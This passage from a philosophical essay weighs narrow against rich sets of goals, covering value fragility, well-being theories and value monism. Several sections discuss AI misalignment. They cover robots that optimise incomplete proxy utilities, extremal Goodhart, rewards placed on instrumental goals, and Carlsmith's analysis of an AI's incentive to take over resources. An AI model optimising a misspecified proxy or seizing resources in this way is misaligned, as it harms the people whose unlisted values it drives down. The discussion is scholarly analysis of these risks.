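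Someone who follows Landsburg's advice need not have narrow goals. A donor who cares about both hunger and cancer may give only to CARE, and so may a donor who cares only about hunger. If CARE's budget grew tenfold, the first donor might switch to the cancer society, but the second never would.

### Specialised companies

Successful companies tend to specialise, which they can do because they trade. One side in the LessWrong thread about complex values took this tendency as a reason to expect rational agents to specialise too, but whether an agent should specialise can depend on whether it can trade. Suppose a woman can make either 2 loaves or 1 cheese in an hour, and her utility is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses. If she works 10 hours and eats only what she makes, she should spend 5 hours on each, which gives her 10 loaves, 5 cheeses and a utility of 50. If she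 can swap loaves for cheeses one for one, she should bake for all 10 hours, make 20 loaves and swap half of them, which gives her 10 of each and a utility of 100.

She makes only one product because she wants to eat a variety of foods. Similarly, a company's owners may earn their money from a single product and spend it on houses, holidays and their children's education.

Trade cannot help with every goal. If Ruth only wants a history of her village to exist, she can teach the cello and pay a historian to write it. If she wants to write it herself, or to make peace with her brother, she has to spend her own time on it. The comparison with companies is therefore good advice about how to earn a living, but not a reason to want fewer things from life.

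### Complex values and a simple future

Whether an agent with many goals pursues only one can also depend on its circumstances. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce bliss. The alien assigns this goal orders of magnitude more utility than all his others. While he cannot achieve it, he lives much like anyone else. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, it will fill the universe with orgasmium, and the future will be simple even though his values are at least as complex as a human's.

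Wei Dai thinks something similar could be true of people. Most human values do not seem to need many resources. A person can enjoy only so many friends or so much music, far less than a galaxy could provide. If only a few values keep benefiting from more resources, those few will largely determine what the future looks like.

The function 3√x + 0.4y shows how this could happen. With 10 units of resources, the agent spends everything on x and seems not to care about y. With 1,000 units, it spends about 14 on x and 986 on y. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but it now has enough resources to reach the point where another unit of x adds less utility than another unit of y.

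This suggests that it might be possible to get almost everything people want by building a superintelligence that has only the values that scale with resources, without describing the others. In the example, an agent that cared only about y would spend all 1,000 units on it and get a utility of 400 under the full function. The best possible result is about 405.6, so leaving out x loses only 1.4%.

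Wei Dai points out that the shortcut assumes values are added together. If the function were √x times y, leaving out x would reduce utility to zero. Even when values add, the shortcut saves very little. The 14 units might include everything Ruth cares about from day to day, and an agent that knew about them could provide them with almost no reduction in y. The only reason to leave them out is that they are hard to describe.

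In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) look more closely at how different value functions rank uses of very large resources. They measure value by gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and set the value of human extinction at zero.

Suppose value is unbounded and linear in resources. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Each parcel of resources adds value independently of the others, so the best future contains as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open what that arrangement is. It might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet with a long history. A planet could contain friendship, art and science, so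 maximizing copies of one thing need not eliminate a rich set of goals.

A bounded function has a maximum that no amount of resources can exceed. For example, suppose the value of R flourishing solar systems is R/(R + 1). One system is worth half of the maximum and 99 are worth 99% of it, so all the other stars in the universe can add only the remaining 1%. An agent with several values of this kind could bring them all close to their maximums at once.

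Bounded and unbounded functions also rank risky options differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, confined to our solar system. A linear function ranks a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, far above a guarantee of this utopia. The bounded function above gives the guarantee a value of 0.5 and the gamble about 0.00001.

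But a bounded function can behave like a linear one. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, anything humanity does adds only a little to an enormous total. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so the function is almost linear over the range humanity can affect. For the same reason, a small donor should choose one charity.

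The bound could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of this kind have serious problems, and that most are still "fussy", meaning that few futures achieve even half of the best feasible value. Suppose the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things are bounded separately at the same level, and one solar system's worth of either is enough to get more than halfway to its bound. A civilisation that filled the universe with good lives would then lose more than half of the achievable value if it also contained one solar system's worth of misery.

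### What it costs to leave out a goal

The harm from leaving out a goal depends on how the goals combine. Suppose Ruth asks a computer program to plan her 10 hours but tells it only about the cello. The program will give no time to the history. If her true function is 3x + 2y, she loses nothing. If it is 3√x + 2√y, she gets 9.5 instead of 11.4, a loss of 17%. If it is xy, she loses everything.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, a claim Carlsmith (2024) quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky's examples include consciousness, the capacity for boredom, and contact with reality, without which people might spend their lives inside machines that feed them pleasant experiences. He does not claim that every loss would be this bad.

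Mathematically, this makes value at least partly a product. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model in which the value of a future is five numbers multiplied together, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The numbers might stand for things like happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand have a value of at least 0.48. If a future scores 1 on four of the numbers and 0.1 on the other, its average score is 0.82, but its value is only 0.1.

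*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving some values out of an agent's goal can greatly reduce utility, even if total utility is the sum of the separate values. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state of the world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a "proxy" utility function that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

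Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better. Losing the missing attributes may not be bad overall, since gains in the others can outweigh the loss.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the result must be bad. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds if and only if, for any proxy, any attribute it omits and any utility level u, however low, the robot will eventually push utility to u or below, provided that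 the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Ruth's functions show why both conditions matter. Suppose x + y can be at most 10, but y can now be negative. With 3x + 2y, the robot can lower y and raise x forever, gaining 1 in utility for each unit exchanged. The set of good states is not compact, and leaving out y does no harm. With 3√x + 2√y, y cannot go below zero, so the loss from leaving it out is limited to 17%.

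With the utility function u = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each unit of a good added raises utility by less than the last, and each unit removed lowers it by more. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a utility of about −0.01. A robot given only x as a goal will push y as low as it can and use the freed resources to increase x. Utility is then about −148 if y can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if it can fall to −10.

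Diminishing marginal value favours pursuing several goals, but it can also make it dangerous to leave one out when simplifying this function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition holds if U and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, if the utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute increases and eventually approaches zero, and if the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never fall below some positive minimum.

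They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, utility is 16. Pursuing only revenue and engagement at first raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, and utility falls to about 14.1.

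Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies preserve that early gain. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any improvement in the proxy is a real one, but this is hard to do when nobody can list the attributes. Or the person could update the proxy regularly, before the robot has changed the world too much. Combining the remedies leads to the best state overall if the person always chooses the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of resources (assuming that U is concave and C is convex). So an agent can do well by pursuing only a few goals at a time, as long as it protects the others and keeps reconsidering which to pursue. For example, a mother might study for an exam every evening for a month without neglecting her children, then return to her other goals.

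An agent can also do worse if one of its goals should be only a means. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an instrumental goal or move on to a terminal goal. The terminal goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer mistakenly attaches a reward to the instrumental goal, even one as small as M/20, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a person who comes to enjoy having savings may never take the trip she was saving for.

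### How far fragility extends

Yudkowsky also claims more broadly that the value an AI achieved would fall off rapidly if someone began to alter an exact definition of worthwhile happiness. His examples do not establish this. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that the examples are very specific ways for values to be "slightly different". Each example removes a whole value, but an altered definition might include every value and get some of the weights slightly wrong.

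Errors of these two kinds can have very different effects. If Ruth's program uses 2.5√x + 2√y when her true function is 3√x + 2√y, it gives the cello 6.1 hours instead of 6.9, and she loses less than 0.5% of her utility. The loss can be larger with a linear function. If the program uses 1.9x + 2y instead of 3x + 2y, it puts every hour into the history, and her utility falls from 30 to 20.

But Ruth's program can only divide up 10 hours. The usual argument for fragility, "extremal Goodhart", concerns an agent that can choose from a vastly larger set of options. Two utility functions that give similar scores to familiar options may give very different scores to strange ones. A very powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function would look for the option that scores highest on it, and that option might be so unlike anything familiar that its high score is no evidence of its true value.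 Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because it needs a much better account of when and why the two functions diverge.

Carlsmith also asks why the argument should apply only to AI. Some of his friends think that endlessly repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine, would be a good future. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, then Yudkowsky should regard what these friends want as worthless, and people should fear one another's ideal futures. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He expects many people's ideal futures to be much better than a universe full of paperclips, the standard example of what an AI with worthless goals might produce. To the extent that he is right, fragility must have limits, which may also be relevant to AI systems.

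Much depends on how hard the agent optimises and how many resources its goals can absorb. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but is slightly mistaken about what those words mean. It is much less clear that this AI would ruin everything than that a paperclip maximiser would. He also points out that an AI might get 99% of its possible utility from few resources, for example if its values have a low bound, and would then have much less to gain from taking the rest.

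A good future may be likely even if only a narrow range of futures is good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but powered flight is common because people set out to achieve it, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes.

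## Whether fewer or easier desires make a better life

Ruth's present goals give her good reason to refuse a pill that would leave her wanting only the cello. Her life might still go better if she took it. Philosophers call how well a life goes for the person living it "well-being". *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge, are good for a person whether or not they want them.

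### Ancient advice to want less

The advice to limit one's desires is much older than this classification. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and says some natural desires are necessary for happiness, the body's ease or life itself. He argues that all our actions aim at freedom from pain and fear, and that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us, so someone with no pain or fear lacks nothing. He thinks this state is easy to reach. Bread and water give the highest pleasure to a hungry person, and once the hunger has gone, an expensive dinner gives no more pleasure than a plain one.

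Epicurus's treatment of death shows how losing a desire can improve a life. Someone who yearns to live forever is bound to be disappointed. Epicurus argues that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and death ends it. A person who accepts this stops yearning for immortality and can enjoy life without it lasting any longer. Epicurus also thinks people should be able to do with little when they don't have much, but he doesn't recommend poverty. He thinks those who need luxury least enjoy it most.

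The argument for fewer desires assumes that nothing is better than being free of pain and trouble. If so, a few modest desires are enough to reach the best state, and adding more can't improve on it. This assumption is hard to believe. Suppose Ruth is comfortable and unafraid, and then hears a string quartet that delights her. Her day seems to have improved, even though she wasn't suffering without the music.

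The Stoics mainly recommended safer aims, rather than fewer. Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in the Roman Empire, distinguished what is in our power, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our health, property and reputation. Anyone who wants things outside her power will sometimes fail to get them. Ruth cannot control whether her brother forgives her, so a Stoic would have her aim to treat him fairly and answer his letters kindly. She would still have five aims, but other people could no longer frustrate this one. However, she would have to believe that she is no worse off if he never speaks to her again. The Stoics believed this because they held that only virtue is good, but few people who love a brother would agree.

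In what tradition regards as his first sermon, the Buddha traces suffering to craving for sensual pleasure, continued existence or non-existence. Getting what one craves does not end the suffering, because nothing lasts and the craving returns. Buddhists do not condemn all wanting, since a person has to want to practise to make progress. Having only one goal does not protect anyone from craving. Nora could crave her marathon more fiercely than Ruth craves any of her five goals, and the yearning for immortality is a single, hopeless goal. The ancient advice is mostly about desires that are hard to satisfy or painful to have, and a goal set of any size can contain those.

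### Different ways to count

A modern version of the question starts from the desire-satisfaction theory. In its simplest form, as Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the theory holds that getting what we want is good in itself for us, and that wanting something that does not happen is bad for us. Most defenders add that stronger desires count for more. A person benefits from getting what she wants even if she does not feel satisfied or know that she got it.

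This leaves open how to combine satisfied and frustrated desires into a measure of a whole life. We could count the satisfied desires, work out the share of desires that are satisfied, or count only the frustrations. Many philosophers subtract frustrations from satisfactions. The table assumes that all desires are equally strong. In its second column, Nora has an extra desire, to win her marathon as well as finish it, and she doesn't win.

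| Measure | Nora | Nora, if she also wants to win | Ruth | Someone with no desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share satisfied | 100% | 50% | 60% | undefined |
| Frustrated desires | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Ruth has the largest number of satisfied desires, while Nora has the highest share of desires satisfied and the fewest frustrated. The two women tie when frustrated desires are subtracted from satisfied ones. If Nora also wants to win, her share falls below Ruth's, but she still has fewer frustrated desires.

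We used some of these numbers earlier to look for a common scale for the two women's utilities. Here each row is a claim about what is good for a person, and examples can count against it. The share of desires satisfied is the least plausible measure. It implies that a man who wants only a biscuit and gets one is better off than a woman who gets 99 of the 100 things she cares about most.

It also matters which desires we count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowing. This doesn't plausibly make Parfit's own life go better, so he suggests counting only desires about one's own life. Some of these can still be fulfilled or frustrated without the person knowing. If an exile's children fail in life partly because of how he raised them, he has not been the successful parent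 he wanted to be, and his life has gone worse even if he never finds out.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”*, objects to counting only desires about oneself toward well-being, because a team's win seems good for a fan even though her desire is about the team. But if some such restriction is right, many of the goals in a rich set have no direct effect on the person's well-being. Even if she would be better off without them, it would not follow that she should give them up, since she never held them for her own benefit.

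### Whether new desires can benefit anyone

The philosopher John Rawls objected that people who base value on desire must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, replied that the theory is better understood as concerning the wants people actually have. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls Barry's version "reactive" because it implies that we can benefit someone only by satisfying desires they already have. On the "proactive" version, we can also benefit them by giving them a new desire and satisfying it, so only this version gives Ruth a reason to collect easy desires.

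In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. In an example of his that Dietz quotes, someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Kate now has one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe this did her a favour. If satisfied desires add nothing and frustrated ones do harm, only the last row of the table matters.

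No one can have fewer than zero frustrations, so on this view nobody can be better off than a person who wants nothing. Ruth, with her child, her cello and her book, would be worse off than someone who has never cared about anything. Suppose a friend introduces you to a dish that you go on to crave on 100 evenings, and you get it on 99 of them. The view implies that your friend has made your life worse, unless the dish also helps you satisfy other desires.

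An antifrustrationist can point out that a pill that wiped out all of Ruth's desires would frustrate her desire to go on loving her child. This is a fair answer for Ruth, but it doesn't help with people who have few desires about the future. Dietz mentions a newborn baby, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover. It seems very bad for any of them to die if they would otherwise have had good lives, yet they don't yet have most of the desires that those lives would have satisfied.

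Kate's case may also be persuasive mainly because wanting a red tree is pointless. A pill that made a withdrawn man want the company of neighbours who already visit him every day would seem much more like a favour, though some of the benefit might come from the pleasure he would now take in their visits.

The reactive version has trouble with desires that a person is already going to have. Dietz imagines a woman who is hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, she now wants the book, and getting it benefits her. A bystander who knew about the hypnosis in advance but couldn't prevent it would also have benefited her by ordering the book beforehand. But if satisfying the new desire adds to her lifetime well-being, it is hard to explain why creating and satisfying it does not. Fehige can explain this, because on his view the book only prevents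 a frustration that the hypnosis would have caused. The same explanation implies that no life is better than one without desires.

### Parfit's drug

Parfit's best-known objection to adding up satisfied desires concerns an addictive drug. He imagines that someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You always have plenty of the drug, so this never happens. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

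Most people would rather not become addicted and would regret it afterwards. But they would have little reason to mind very much, and their regret might be far weaker than the desire they felt each morning. If the morning desire has a strength of 20 and the daily regret a strength of 2, the drug adds 18 to the balance every day, or 6,570 a year. The share of desires satisfied also rises. If Ruth took the drug for a year, and we counted her wish not to be addicted as a single desire, she would have satisfied 368 of 371 desires, or 99% instead of 60%. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug would improve her life at all. Of the measures in the table, only the number of frustrations fits his view, because it rises by one.

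Parfit rejects the idea that we should ignore any desire a person would prefer not to have. A woman in agony, for example, strongly wants not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, since the state would not be painful if she didn't mind it. If we ignored her desire, we would have to conclude that agony cannot be bad for her.

His own solution is to distinguish "summative" theories, which add up all of a person's desires, from "global" theories, which count only her preferences about her whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. Global theories leave out her desire for this morning's injection because it is local. They count her preference not to live as an addict, which she formed with all those mornings in mind, and so they imply that the drug makes her life worse.

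Parfit also imagines choosing between fifty years of great happiness and achievement and endless years barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On a summative theory, the drab life is better if it lasts long enough. Parfit doesn't believe this, and expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

Heathwood thinks neither case succeeds. The drug case may not be possible on Parfit's account of pleasure, which treats an experience as pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it. An addict who strongly wants the injection during the injection would then enjoy it, which makes the drug hard to distinguish from a morning coffee. The remaining difference is that the addict wishes she didn't have the habit. Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her disapproving of her own innocent pleasures. It would be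 best for her to lose the disapproval, but if she can't, she is still better off with the pleasures.

He uses a series of lives to argue against the second case. Most people would gladly swap fifty excellent years for a hundred that were 95% as good. They would then swap those for two hundred years that were 95% as good as the hundred, and so on. After 60 swaps, the quality is below 5% of the original. If each swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first. Someone who approves of every swap but still prefers the first life to the last has inconsistent global preferences, and a theory based on those preferences has the same problem.

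### When the preference about the whole life changes too

Even if Parfit is right about the drug, his case is easy for global theories, because the person would prefer not to be addicted whether or not she had taken the drug. Ruth's cello pill is a harder case. Before taking it, she prefers a life with all five of her goals. Afterwards, she might consider her life as a whole and prefer a life devoted to the cello.

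Parfit shows that judging what is better for someone only by the preferences they actually have leads to a contradiction. Suppose a man stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad he did, but would have been just as glad if he had gone to a party instead. If only his actual preferences mattered, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit concludes that we should also consider the preferences the man would have had if he had chosen differently, and how strong they would have been. If he would have been mildly glad to be at the party and is very glad to have read *King Lear*, reading was better for him.

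This is a sensible way to compare evenings, but it has a startling result when the choice changes what a person wants. In Heathwood's example, a billionaire offers you a new city, a new career and new friends, none of which appeals to you, on the condition that you never see your family or present friends again. A drug will gradually make you want everything in the new life and stop missing the old one, so you will satisfy far more of your desires than if you refused. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, just as you might be better off trying an unfamiliar cuisine that you don't want now but would love. He also says that he would turn down the offer, and that refusing does not seem irrational.

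His position lets us say that the cello pill might be better for Ruth and that she may reasonably refuse it. But appealing to global preferences doesn't settle whether the narrow life is better, because a strong enough pill can change her preferences about whole lives as well as her desires for particular things. If it made her fanatically attached to her new life, a theory that compares the strength of global preferences would rank that life above the one she has now.

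### Desires that shrink to fit

People's desires often adapt to what they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as a model for adaptive preferences, which form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. Martha Nussbaum has argued that adaptive preferences make desire a poor guide to justice, because women who have grown up without schooling, property or decent health care may not ask for them.

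The objection is strongest against theories that count removing a desire as just as good as satisfying it. On such a theory, a government that persuaded girls not to want an education would have done as much for them as one that built schools, and at a much lower cost. On a theory that counts satisfied desires, building schools would be better, but only if the girls wanted to learn or later came to want to.

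Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes them from the fox's sour grapes by asking how the person assesses the preference. A man who loses his sight, gives up painting and comes to love the piano may fully endorse the change, and it would be odd to distrust his love of the piano because he would have kept painting if he could. The test is less reassuring when a woman's upbringing has shaped both her desires and the standards she uses to assess them.

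A stricter test is what a person would want if better informed. Murphy (1999) quotes Richard Brandt's proposal that a desire is irrational if it cannot survive repeated, clear awareness of the facts, and Peter Railton's that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances. A woman who believes that girls can't learn mathematics might well want to study it once she learned that they can, but information does not remove every strange desire.

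Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could make great progress in a useful branch of applied mathematics and is free to pursue it, but he still prefers to count grass. If his well-being depends on his informed desires, counting grass could be the best life for him. Parfit adds the more disturbing case of someone who, knowing all the alternatives, most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being caught.

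Many people find these conclusions unacceptable, which is a reason to think that a good life depends partly on what a person wants and not only on whether she gets it. Parfit suggests that an objective list might include, for example, moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and awareness of true beauty. He also discusses a composite view, on which it is best for someone to have such goods and to want them. On either view, the grass-counter's life lacks much of what makes a life good.

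The case is evidence against worthless goals, whether few or many, but it doesn't show that his mistake is to want only one thing. If he devoted himself just as completely to mathematics, he would still have a single goal, but his life would seem much less wasted. If he also wanted to count roof tiles, lamp posts and gravel, he would have more goals, but they would be no better. On an objective list theory, narrowness is a disadvantage only if a person needs several of the goods on the list and her narrow goals lead her to neglect some of them.

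### When narrowing is prudent

Judged by her present goals, Ruth loses nothing by giving up a hopeless wish, though she may lose something by giving up one that could still come true. According to theories of well-being, dropping a hopeless wish can also improve her life. If arthritis permanently ended her cello playing, she would be prudent to learn to want something else, whether we care about her happiness, the number of her frustrated desires, or the balance of satisfied and frustrated ones. The women Nussbaum describes are often in a different position, because laws and customs that look permanent can change.

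To test whether narrower desires are also better in themselves, suppose Ruth could satisfy all five of her desires as surely as Nora satisfies her one. Ruth would then lead 5 to 1, both in satisfied desires and in the balance of satisfied over frustrated ones. The two women would tie on the other measures, since each would have satisfied 100% of her desires and have no frustrations. Nora would also do no better than tie under Epicurus's ceiling, provided that Ruth's extra desires bring her no pain or fear. Having fewer desires is an advantage only when some of the extra ones would be frustrated, or when pursuing or having them does harm.

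The Buddhist account of craving suggests one such harm. If intense wanting is itself a form of suffering, each craving makes a person suffer even when she gets what she wants, and she would be better off with fewer. How much better depends on how the wanting feels. A desire to play in a concert causes her a lot of suffering if she lies awake for months worrying about it, but if she spends those months looking forward to it, she may enjoy the wait as much as the concert.

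## Whether human values reduce to one

A hedonist would say that Ruth's cello, child, book, mountains and brother are good for her only because they give her pleasure or spare her pain. If so, her rich set of goals is a list of means to one end, and the only question is whether a different list would bring her more pleasure.

Monism is the view that there is one basic value, and pluralism is the view that there are several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) separates pluralism about basic values from the much weaker claim that many different things are valuable, which almost everyone accepts. G. E. Moore, for example, thought many kinds of things are good but all share one indefinable property, goodness. Some theories are monist in name only, such as a theory on which only well-being matters but well-being consists of pleasure, health and a sense of achievement,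 which are three separate values. According to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, Hegel, Bentham, Mill and Moore all assumed some form of monism, and pluralism became the dominant view only relatively recently.

### Sidgwick's case for pleasure

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Sidgwick argued that happiness is the only ultimate good, but he first set out cases that seem to count against this view. A man may prefer knowing a painful truth to half-believing a comfortable fiction. Another may choose freedom and poverty over luxurious servitude because he hates being subject to someone else's will, not because he expects freedom to feel better. Sidgwick conceded that these men want something besides a state of mind. If the first man learns that what he took to be the truth was false, he will think he chose wrongly, even if the experience was just what he expected.

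Sidgwick thought that such preferences do not survive calm reflection, because we can justify valuing truth or freedom only by what they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. He also appealed to common sense, since people seemed to him to praise things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. They are most impressed by knowledge when it proves useful, and they tend to complain of wasted effort when a line of research seems unlikely to lead to anything useful.

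He tried to explain why most people dislike this conclusion. The word "pleasure" suggests the coarser kinds. The pursuit of happiness sounds selfish, although he meant everyone's happiness. And people who aim only at their own happiness tend to get less of it, so even a hedonist has reason to want other things for their own sake.

Sidgwick's last argument is that people need a standard for comparing goods such as truth, beauty and freedom with one another and with happiness. They have to decide, for example, how far to pursue truth when it means sacrificing beauty, or freedom when it will cause pain. He argued that happiness can provide the standard, since we can ask how much of it each good brings. He said he had found no other systematic answer that deserved serious consideration.

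The appeal to common sense is weaker than it looks, because people usually enjoy getting what they value. A woman who valued knowledge for its own sake would also take pleasure in it, and probably more pleasure the more she valued it. We should therefore expect the proportion that Sidgwick noticed whether or not he was right. The argument from choice has a gap too, because needing a common standard to choose between values is no evidence that one exists.

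Monism is also simpler than pluralism. In science, that would be a reason to prefer it if both theories explained the same observations, but it isn't obvious that they do. A hedonist has to explain away the preference for painful truth, which a pluralist can take at face value. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that the simpler a monist's account of the good is, the worse it is likely to explain the complexity of people's choices. If the monist makes the account more complex, it gets closer to pluralism. Even hedonism may need more than one basic value, because it must explain why pain is bad as well as why pleasure is good.

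### Rawls on dominant ends

Rawls examines the argument from choice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and concludes that pleasure cannot play the role Sidgwick needs it to. He calls an end "dominant" if it takes absolute precedence over all others, and "inclusive" if it is a plan of life that orders many aims.

Rawls imagines how a hedonist might settle on pleasure by ruling out other ends. The hedonist assumes that people can resolve conflicts between their aims rationally only if all those aims are means to one dominant end. This end can't be happiness, because Rawls thinks a person is happy when she is successfully carrying out a rational plan, so she needs the plan first. It can't plausibly be power or wealth, because pursuing either without moderation would be inhuman. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, proposed serving God, and concluded that we should prefer health to sickness,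 or a long life to a short one, only so far as this serves God. But his rule gives no guidance where God's intentions are unclear. The hedonist therefore chooses pleasure, meaning agreeable feeling, which at least seems measurable and doesn't commit anyone to a single pursuit.

Rawls's reply depends on what "pleasure" means. Sidgwick elsewhere defined it as feeling that a person apprehends as desirable or, when she compares feelings, preferable. On that definition, telling her to choose the greater pleasure amounts to telling her to choose the feeling she prefers, which doesn't help if she can't decide. The hedonist could instead treat pleasantness as a definite, measurable quality of experience, like warmth. But Rawls argues that caring about this one quality above everything else would then be as unbalanced as caring only about power.

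Measurement wouldn't settle every choice between pleasures either. Suppose Ruth can spend the evening at a concert that gives her pleasure of intensity 10 for one hour, or at home with pleasure of intensity 3 for four hours. If she multiplies intensity by duration, home scores 12 and the concert 10. If she thinks intense pleasures deserve extra weight and squares the intensity first, the concert scores 100 and home 36. She can't work out which formula to use from the feelings themselves. Aristotle's good man and Petrarch, both of whom Rawls mentions, also rely on standards they did not get from pleasure. The good man prefers a year of noble life to many humdrum ones, and Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain.

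John Stuart Mill made it harder for hedonists to reduce human values to pleasure by ranking the pleasures of the intellect above any quantity of bodily pleasure. If no amount of bodily pleasure can outweigh intellectual pleasure, the two look like separate values, and the hedonist no longer has a single scale for measuring both.

Rawls admits that subordinating all our aims to one end does not strictly violate the principles of rational choice, but he says it still "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad", because people's aims are heterogeneous and so is their good.

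The objection about measuring pleasure is a good argument, but the charge of madness is an intuition. Rawls's explanation adds little support, because it assumes that people's aims are fundamentally heterogeneous, which monists dispute. The intuition also seems to depend on imagining someone who has many aims and suppresses all but one. Nora isn't suppressing anything when she trains for her marathon, because she has no other final goals. We might find her strange or feel sorry for her, but Rawls gives no further reason to call her irrational. His intuition is some evidence, but so is Sidgwick's calm reflection, which supports the opposite conclusion.

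The argument about measurement also does not affect monist theories that specify what makes outcomes good without offering a method for making decisions. A hedonist could agree that nobody can choose a career by adding up pleasures and still hold that the best career is the one that brings the most pleasure. But she could no longer argue that pleasure must be the only value because people need it to make choices.

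### Testing a proposed reduction

Besides the goods already mentioned, Frankena's list includes consciousness, strength, achievement, self-expression, peace, security, moral virtue, and harmony in one's own life. A pluralist need not accept every item, but a monist has to show that all but one are either worthless or valuable only as means to something else.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a happiness maximiser that drops freedom to illustrate a general test. If A matters only as a means to B, an agent that is good at getting B will replace A as soon as it finds something that yields more B.

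*Fake Utility Functions* applies the test to someone who claims that complexity is the only thing worth maximising. Asked about a mother's love for her daughter, he answers that a superintelligent AI pursuing complexity would notice how complex their relationship is and encourage it. But an AI pursuing only complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex. His defence also suggests that he already values love, since he recommends complexity because it would protect a mother's love. If he valued only complexity, he would say that her love is worth having only while it makes the world more complex.

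Yudkowsky's example removes freedom and keeps happiness. Sidgwick tried nearly the opposite test, imagining a degree of freedom that certainly did nothing for general happiness. He thought it paradoxical to suppose that people would still consider such freedom desirable.

Both of them could be right that something essential is missing. Under the utility function xy, the cello and the history are each worth nothing without the other, yet neither is a means to the other. If freedom and happiness are complementary in the same way, freedom without happiness may be worthless even though freedom is a final goal. So Sidgwick's test doesn't show that freedom is only a means to happiness. Moore's similar idea of organic unity is that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

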